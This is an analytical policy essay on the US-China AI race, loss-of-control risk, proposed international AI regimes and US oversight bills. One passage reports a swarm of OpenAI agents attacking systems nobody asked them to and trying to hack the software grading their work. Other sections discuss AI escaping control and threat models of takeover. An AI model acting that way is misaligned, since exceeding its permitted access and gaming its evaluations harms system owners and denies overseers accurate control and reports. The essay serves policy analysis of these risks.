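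Anthropic's decision to delay training a model provides a small test of how much waiting might slow a developer. Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model used for the estimate slightly underestimated the effect. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

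Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. The forecasters expect these waits to have a larger effect if companies keep them up while AI takes over AI research:

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
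|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

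The measures that Anthropic has adopted would use up very little of a lead of several months, so the claim that any safety measure lets China win is wrong. But they also provide very little extra time. In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Even if the United States had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, a slowdown that long could use up all of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could have, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

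A slowdown might shrink the American lead by less than this subtraction implies. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows, and part of the lead will survive. But an independent Chinese breakthrough would erase that advantage, and nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much of their progress comes from copying. Anthropic also describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finishing line. In such a contest, a country that uses up its lead by slowing down would have to rebuild it before it could slow down again.

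### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark rejects the strategy because he thinks both sides would lose the race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than its rival, but he calls the race to human-level AI a "suicide race" because people are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them. An American system that nobody could control would overthrow the American government as readily as the Chinese one. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a nonhuman Big Brother rather than an eternal 1991.

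Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He wouldn't believe a company that claimed to be hiding its plan from competitors, because it would have every reason to share the method. If the company lost the race, it would be much better off with a rival's AI under control than with one that nobody controlled.

Amodei accepts that loss of control is a real danger, but doesn't think it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He believes that training models carefully, inspecting what happens inside them and being willing to hold them back could make the risks very small. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it".

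Events in 2026 partly support Tegmark. Amodei himself describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. The episode, named after the AI company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. The agents came from a leading company in a democracy, so a democratic lead doesn't in itself make AI controllable. However, the incident also supports Amodei's view that researchers can now study how AI goes wrong in real systems, which they couldn't do with the weaker models of 2023.

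Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Governments would let companies sell any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Nobody could deploy a system of human-level ability without a numerical safety guarantee, like the ones regulators demand for jet engines. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, without a treaty, and to coordinate later.

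The comparison with medicines fails in an important way, because a country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own patients even if its neighbours sell it, while an American ban on AI that nobody can control won't protect Americans if China builds it. Self-interest is enough to make both governments hold back only if both believe that control is unlikely, because a government that expects to keep control will see the other side's restraint as an opportunity. The line between a tool and an independent agent has also become harder to draw since 2024, because companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

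People's views of the race depend heavily on which disaster they think is more likely. One reader of Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would accept a good deal of extra risk from AI to keep China from leading, while someone who put the chance of permanent authoritarianism below 1%, close to the 80,000 Hours estimate, would accept very little. None of these probabilities rests on much evidence.

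### Would the rival wait to lose?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a different objection, which applies even if the United States is sure to finish first. It starts from what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If China's leaders believe this too, they would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project or start a war before it succeeded. The danger is greater if AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Amodei fears, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while the deterrent still works.

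Katzke and Futerman warn of two more dangers. A system strong enough to overwhelm a rival's armed forces would be very hard for its owners to control, and a race leaves them less time to learn how. If they did control it, a few people in the winning country would hold power that its courts and legislature could hardly check.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which is easier to escape than the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The difference shows up in how much a government values each outcome. In this example the numbers are invented, and a higher one is better for the government making the choice:

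| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each government does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is racing or holding back. With these numbers, a government should hold back whenever it is more than 50% confident that the other will. Changing the 2 to a 4, so that winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Each government then does better by racing, even if it trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of war, loss of control and damage to democracy make winning alone worth less than mutual restraint. An American official who thinks those dangers are small will see a prisoner's dilemma.

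In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to dominate the world with AI, they argue, because it would expect its rivals to stop it, first by spying and covert interference with training, then by cyberattacks, and finally by bombing its data centres. They also want to keep AI chips from terrorists and make more chips in the United States. But they oppose a secret American crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and respond.

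If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, the entente cannot count on turning a moderate lead into a decisive one. But the deterrence they propose has weaknesses too. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but an ordinary training run and a bid for world domination may look the same from outside. A government that waited for proof might therefore act too late, while acting early could start a war over a harmless project. Bombing might not end a project anyway, because a copy of the model may be stored elsewhere and researchers who were away from the site would still know how to rebuild it. Deterrence also does not prevent loss of control if both sides believe they are staying safely below the threshold.

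Lifland would try to build trust first. He wants the United States to pause AI development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop, but he supports coordinating with them as far as possible. He has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. A lead could plausibly give China a reason to bargain, but a government that is far behind may also fear that an agreement would keep it behind.

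### The democracy in the strategy

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, criticises the entente for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It calls Amodei's argument strange because he admits that the Chinese are the people most likely to suffer from Chinese AI, yet offers this as a reason to help arm the United States. It also points out that the American president had recently invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

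This objection is partly right. An American lead might deter China from conquering its neighbours, but it would do much less for people in Chinese cities, where police already use facial recognition. Amodei hopes the coalition could also limit what autocracies do at home, though he doesn't explain how, short of threats. However, his fear of conquest doesn't depend on China being unusually aggressive today. A government with an unbeatable army might want things it would not have risked pursuing before.

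To limit the danger from democracies themselves, Amodei proposes that they use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, keep fully autonomous weapons out of domestic policing, and have courts and legislatures oversee their use abroad. But the government that would lead his coalition has already tried to force his company to drop its own limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. It is uncertain whether a democracy could survive having such power even without a foreign rival, and a rival gives its leaders a permanent excuse to postpone the limits.

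For the entente to work, its lead has to be secure against theft and sabotage and long enough that it can give some of it up, the AI has to be controllable, and the leading country has to remain a democracy. Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Going faster lengthens the lead but leaves less time to learn how to control the AI. Locking down the labs, as Aschenbrenner wanted, protects the lead from spies but also hides the work from journalists, legislators and rival companies, who might notice a plan to misuse it. Independent evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic has accepted, would help with this only if they can report what they find to someone outside. AI that follows orders more reliably is less likely to escape control but more useful to a president who wants to ignore a court.

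The case for export controls is stronger than the case for racing. If advanced AI is uncontrollable, slowing China's progress still gives people more time, while speeding up at home brings the disaster closer. But no part of the strategy is safe if the leading democracy turns authoritarian. A large lead would then be worse than a small one, since no other country could resist. Legislators who want a lead in AI and also limits on the government therefore have to pass the limits first, because a government that already has overwhelming AI has little reason to accept them.

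## Who would hold power in an international AI regime?

Lifland doubts that any lead over China would last long enough to make advanced AI safe, so he wants the United States to negotiate a joint slowdown. Such an agreement would give an authoritarian regime some say over AI in other countries. How much depends on who writes the rules, who inspects, who can veto decisions and who enforces them. Different bodies can hold these powers. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but only the UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions.

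### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American plan for controlling the atomic bomb to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the plan called for a new international authority that would own and control everything dangerous in the production of nuclear fuel. Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the agreement (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*).

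Five countries, including the Soviet Union, could veto any penalty in the Security Council, so one of them could build a secret bomb and then block its own punishment. Baruch responded, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." Australia's foreign minister cabled the passage home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The audience applauded, but *Time* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

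The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported to Washington that June. Only the United States had any, and under Baruch's plan it would give them up after the controls were working, by which time foreigners would have inspected Soviet mines and laboratories. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, correctly explains that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States had the majority. In December the commission backed a version of the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission's findings, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's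 *1946*, still gave wilful violators no veto.

A different voting rule might not have saved the plan. Stalin was building his own bomb, which he tested in 1949. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but may not have believed an agreement was possible or desirable. Still, Gromyko's objection was reasonable whatever his motives. A country that expects to be outvoted has little reason to let its rivals decide when to punish it. But if it keeps a veto, nobody can use the regime to punish it. The countries most able to build what the regime forbids are usually the ones that can insist on a veto.

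### How authoritarian governments misuse Interpol

Baruch's critics feared that a powerful democracy would run the regime. Interpol illustrates the opposite problem. It helps police in 196 countries find criminals who cross borders, and its constitution bars it from political activity. A member country can ask Interpol to issue a red notice for a fugitive, which asks police worldwide to find the person and hold them for extradition. Interpol can't force anyone to act on the notice, but border guards often do.

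Some governments have used these notices against their critics. China obtained one against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, and Interpol did not delete it until 2018. Later that year Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer on his honeymoon, because Bahrain had obtained a notice against him. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain, which should have prevented the notice. Interpol cancelled it within days, but he spent more than two months in a Thai jail.

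Governments can misuse Interpol without taking it over. Any member can request a notice that describes a dissident as a terrorist or a fraudster, and a small staff has to find the false requests among thousands of honest ones. Interpol has tightened its checks and lets people appeal. It remains useful for catching ordinary criminals, which is one reason democracies stay in it.

Officials at an international AI agency may also fear their own governments. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, was president of Interpol when he disappeared on a trip home in 2018. A Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. Whether or not Meng was guilty, an inspector from an authoritarian state will know that his government could punish his family, who still live there.

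### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for an AI regime with real power comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades.

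The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Training would be illegal above 10^24 operations, which would rule out some models that companies had already trained by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need permission to train models between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could train smaller models, and people could go on using existing AI. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored buildings.

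An Executive Council would run the treaty proposed by Scher and his co-authors. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could overrule the technical body that did the daily work. The head of that body could tighten or loosen some limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The treaty would in effect give China the veto that Baruch wanted to deny the Soviet Union.

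The veto also covers surprise inspections. If American spies suspected a secret data centre in China, the council could order an inspection only with China's consent. Under the treaty, both countries would therefore keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and would share the technical body's records. A country that found cheating could impose sanctions and, if those failed, try to disrupt the project. Enforcement would depend on what the two powers were willing to do to each other, much as it does in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

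Everybody else would have less protection. Suppose a French university wants to train a medium-sized model. It would have to disclose all its code and training data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before it started. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, and the clause doesn't limit their reasons. A Chinese inspector could object to a model because its training data described the Tiananmen Square massacre, and an American inspector could hold up a competitor of an American company. This weakness is closer to Interpol's than to the Security Council's, because one government could act alone against people in another country.

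The rules on information could also put whistleblowers at risk. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments, unfiltered. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, and members would have to offer them asylum. But if the duty to share information took priority over that protection, the Chinese government could learn the identity of an engineer in Shanghai who reported a hidden data centre.

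The treaty's most intrusive part is its control of research. Scher and colleagues would forbid research that reduces the computing power needed to train AI. They prefer this to monitoring home computers, which they oppose even if those computers become sufficient to train dangerous AI. Each country would need an agency to track who works near the forbidden topics and punish anyone who breaks the ban. The two powers could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so most citizens would never meet an inspector, but a ban on publishing some mathematics and computer science is a serious restriction in a free country. China's government can already do most of this to its own scientists, so the new powers would change more in a democracy.

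Scher and his co-authors accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If an AI company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strong for readers who fear tyranny and expect superintelligence soon, but weaker for those who think it is far off, because the agency would start watching researchers immediately.

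There is little evidence that the United States or China would sign the draft. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training. The draft would require China to hand over copies of models on request. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

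### China's new organisation and the other plans of 2026

Governments are setting up or proposing much weaker regimes. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined, and in August WAICO was still deciding on its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

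WAICO doesn't look like a body for stopping dangerous AI. Chinese officials promised in 2025 that each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, presents WAICO as a voice for developing countries and mentions 5,000 training places for their citizens, which the Shanghai conference also announced. Caixin Global (2026) sees an ambition to lead in technical standards and infrastructure. China could gain considerable influence that way without inspecting anybody. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai and buys Chinese data centres may well adopt Chinese standards, including ones that make it easier for the police to read what people write.

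Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants the group to agree to a "Manchester Compact". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham, the prime minister, was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The compact would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and that AI is kept from bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced these requirements, names nobody to enforce them. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

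In the same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. Six countries and ten companies had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China.

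| Regime | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who can veto | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The atomic authority, under a treaty | The authority | Nobody, over penalties | UN members |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Either of the two | Member countries, by sanctions or disruption |
| WAICO | Members, under arrangements unsettled in August 2026 | No inspectors reported | Unsettled | No powers reported |
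| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 governments | Independent experts | In practice any G20 member, since the group works by consensus | Nobody named |
| UN framework (proposed) | Countries, in talks yet to come | An independent body, not yet designed | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Its signatories | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Any signatory can decline | Nobody |

Only the two regimes at the top would have real enforcement powers, and neither exists. Because the Paris Call lacks such powers, there is little reason to oppose it for fear of a world tyranny or to rely on it to prevent loss of control.

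### What Chinese official sources say about loss of control

A treaty on loss of control is possible only if the Chinese Communist Party thinks it could happen. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually stark warning by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, Qing Yuan warned, it might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival, and no country could handle such risks alone. Eleven days later the journal's website (求是网, 2026) repeated the passage in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

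According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post notes reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing Yuan also does not call for slowing down.

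There is other evidence of a shared interest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two countries would do "some joint guardrails" on AI. China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system that nobody can direct would threaten it as much as anyone. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from keeping the Party in control.

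Most of Qing Yuan's essay, however, fits the view that China is positioning itself for influence. It criticizes unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the UN, and it promotes WAICO. It rejects a single model of regulation and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. In July, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"), had cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as proof that the market-led American approach neglects safety. The same article found European regulation too strict and presented China favorably by comparison.

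China's official language has also varied. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), two months before the *Qiushi* essay China dismissed warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering" and was more immediately worried that people would use AI to cause social disorder. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria argued that Xi's speech in July made most sense if its author regarded AI as a normal technology.

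The two readings are compatible, since a government can fear losing control of AI and still want to write the rules. But the essay committed China to nothing. China would give much better evidence of shared interest by letting a foreign inspector into a Chinese data centre, or by reporting an incident at a Chinese lab before anybody else discovered it. Qing Yuan admits that distrust has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, so progress on either would also be stronger evidence than a joint project on weather warnings.

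Even if China were sincere, it would probably want a narrow agreement. The Party shares democracies' interest in keeping AI under human control, but not their interest in limiting how the people in control use it. Qing Yuan insists that each country may choose its own form of governance. A treaty on those terms might help prevent loss of control everywhere while leaving the Chinese police free to use facial recognition against protesters. If democracies insisted that the treaty also protect civil liberties, the negotiations might fail.

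### Authoritarian members or a dominant democracy

How dangerous authoritarian members are depends on what one government can do without the others' agreement. If it can only block decisions, it can protect its own projects and weaken the regime, but it can't use the regime to reach people abroad. Interpol notices are dangerous to dissidents because one country's request can lead to an arrest in another. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the clause easiest for authoritarian governments to misuse is the one that lets inspectors refuse other countries' training runs. Negotiators could require both powers to agree before inspectors refuse a run that meets the published rules. That would make political refusals harder, but it would also let one country stop inspectors from blocking a dangerous model.

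A regime under a single democratic power would avoid Chinese obstruction. It would also have no member strong enough to resist if that democracy turned authoritarian or used the regime for its own advantage. The United States could do this without breaking any rules if it could write them and had a permanent majority, as it did in 1946. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it hard to assume that a president would use such power only for safety. Other countries would expect such misuse and might refuse to join, and a halt without China would fail anyway.

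Domination by one country is the greater danger in a regime that can stop AI projects, because a rival's veto is one of the few things that could prevent such domination. Authoritarian influence is the more realistic worry in a body that sets standards and has no inspectors, though the harm would be slow and democracies could refuse to adopt the standards.

A joint regime of the United States and China would leave out the almost four-fifths of the world's people who live in neither country. The two governments might check each other on secret training runs and still agree to ignore what each did at home or to weaker countries. If American democracy failed, both members of the council would be authoritarian. Scher and colleagues allow for more members and expect other powerful countries to bargain for seats. Each new member with a veto would make it harder to collude, but also harder to decide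 anything.

### Would a treaty become a world government?

Thiel and Caplan fear a world state more than any particular agency. A government has its own soldiers or police, raises taxes, punishes people directly and can usually stop parts of its territory from leaving. The technical body in Scher's treaty would not be a government by these standards, because it would have no army, the United States and China would fund it, and national governments would punish researchers who broke the rules. But small countries could not easily stay out, because the treaty denies non-members the chips they would need for advanced AI, and members could act against a country that tried to build superintelligence. For the advanced AI industry, the arrangement would be close to joint rule by the United States and China.

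Caplan is right that international bodies can acquire powers their first members would have refused. Leagues of states have sometimes become a single state. Thirteen American states formed a confederation in 1781 that had no power to tax, and eight years later they had replaced it with a federal government that could. Six European countries agreed in 1951 to manage their coal and steel together. That agreement grew into the European Union, which has a parliament, a court whose rulings bind its members, and a currency that most of them share.

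Far more treaties have remained treaties than have grown into governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957, and its members strengthened its inspections in the 1990s after Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from it. It still could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The UN Charter provided for countries to place troops at the Security Council's disposal, but no country ever signed the necessary agreement. Even the European Union has no army of its own, and Britain left it in 2020. The American states did form a government, but they shared a language and had just fought a war on the same side, unlike the United States and China.

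An AI treaty would be under more pressure to expand than most treaties, because inspectors would have more places to watch as training became cheaper. But more inspection doesn't merge countries, since two hostile governments could monitor every data centre on Earth without either agreeing to take orders from the other.

It is easier to imagine one of the two powers collapsing, or secretly gaining a decisive lead in AI, than both handing their armies to an international body. The dominant power would then inherit a register of the world's AI chips, lists of the people who know how to build advanced AI, and inspectors already on site. The treaty would have made world domination easier even though it never became a world government.

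## Can AI oversight be designed so that it is hard to seize?

The founders of an oversight regime can make it harder to abuse by defining its powers narrowly, giving courts a say, letting orders expire and choosing inspections that reveal little. American legislators faced these choices in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

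- The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it.
- The MONITOR Act, which the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

Congress has not passed any of them.

### Triggers that are hard to stretch

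Patel warned that a government could stretch a term like "catastrophic risk" to cover almost anything it disliked. Legislators can make that harder by writing numbers and specific causes into the definition. In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

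- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that nobody could get from public sources
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or a user.

Patel's chatbot that criticises the president's tariffs doesn't fit the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. An official might claim that its criticism wiped a billion dollars off the stock market, but the bill doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage. A model that refuses to help with surveillance doesn't fit either. The model that refuses unconstitutional military orders is a closer case, because an official could argue that it was escaping a user's control and that soldiers would die as a result. The government must also find that a catastrophic risk is "imminent"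 before it blocks a model, but the bill defines that word merely as present or impending, which leaves officials much of their discretion.

A narrow definition also misses some real dangers. It wouldn't cover a model that helped 60 people commit 60 separate murders, because it includes the words "single incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left those words out.

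The July bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency can raise that threshold but not lower it, so an ambitious official can't extend the agency's reach to small companies. But as training takes fewer operations, equally capable models will fall below the threshold, and the agency will have no power over them unless Congress changes the law.

### Disclosure, and what happens if the agency does nothing

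Under a law that only requires disclosure, companies don't need officials' approval to release a model. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares existing laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A hostile official could fine a company for a late report but couldn't use the disclosure requirement to stop its model. The drawback is that a company can report that its model might help someone make a virus, then release it anyway. Disclosure prevents a disaster only if customers, courts or legislators react in time.

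Even a duty to report needs clear terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled.

The same document examines a compromise between disclosure and licensing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to test each leading model before release but couldn't block it, and if CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. An official could no longer punish a company by stalling its application. But the tests would be only as good as CAISI's staffing allowed, and a president who wanted a friend's model released could cut CAISI's budget.

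Under a licensing law, a company has to wait if the agency does nothing. The MONITOR Act takes this approach, and Hashim and his co-authors say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the government already decides which models companies may release, a licensing law could give those companies more protection, because a judge could compare a refusal with the law's requirements. A delay is harder to fight, because although American companies can sue an agency for unreasonable delay, the lawsuit also takes time.

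### Courts, expiry dates and divided authority

The July FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders but limit them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

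These rules would make it hard to repeat what happened with Americans' phone records, when officials relied for years on a secret interpretation of the law. The expiry dates offer less protection, because the official who wants the order also decides whether to renew it. American presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. Requiring a vote of Congress would make renewal much harder, though a deadlocked Congress might also let a justified order lapse. Even without renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could stop a company for 135 days, which may be long enough to make it give in.

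The bill would send all court challenges to the federal trial court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit, so a company fighting an emergency order couldn't go to court in San Francisco. The venue matters because Anthropic won against the Pentagon in San Francisco but lost in the D.C. Circuit.

Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a leading model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a president from using an older, vaguer law for the same purpose. This rule wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon excluded the company on a different ground, as a supply chain risk.

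Another safeguard is to require more than one person's agreement. Under the July bill, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor with a government licence, and an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. But the order needs only the Secretary's finding, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, who licenses the auditors and must revoke a licence if new technology has made an auditor's methods obsolete. An administration that wanted friendlier auditors could probably use this rule to remove existing ones by declaring their methods obsolete.

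The bill guards more carefully against AI companies influencing the auditors. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, would report on their independence every year. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the public couldn't get the auditors' assessments through freedom of information requests. This would keep dangerous details secret but make a biased assessment harder to notice.

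Anthropic has proposed dividing authority more strictly. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) explains that under a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a trigger similar to the FRONTIER Act's, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that courts can enforce, but warns that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

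### Who could block a model under the three proposals

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce |
| On what grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk | The developer lacks the required approval | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who tests models or safeguards | Private auditors with a government licence | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
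| What appeal | A quick hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | No special procedure reported | "Due process", according to the sponsors |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which neither of the other proposals addresses directly. These powers would be useful for preventing loss of control, but a captured agency could also use them to hold back one company while its rival caught up.

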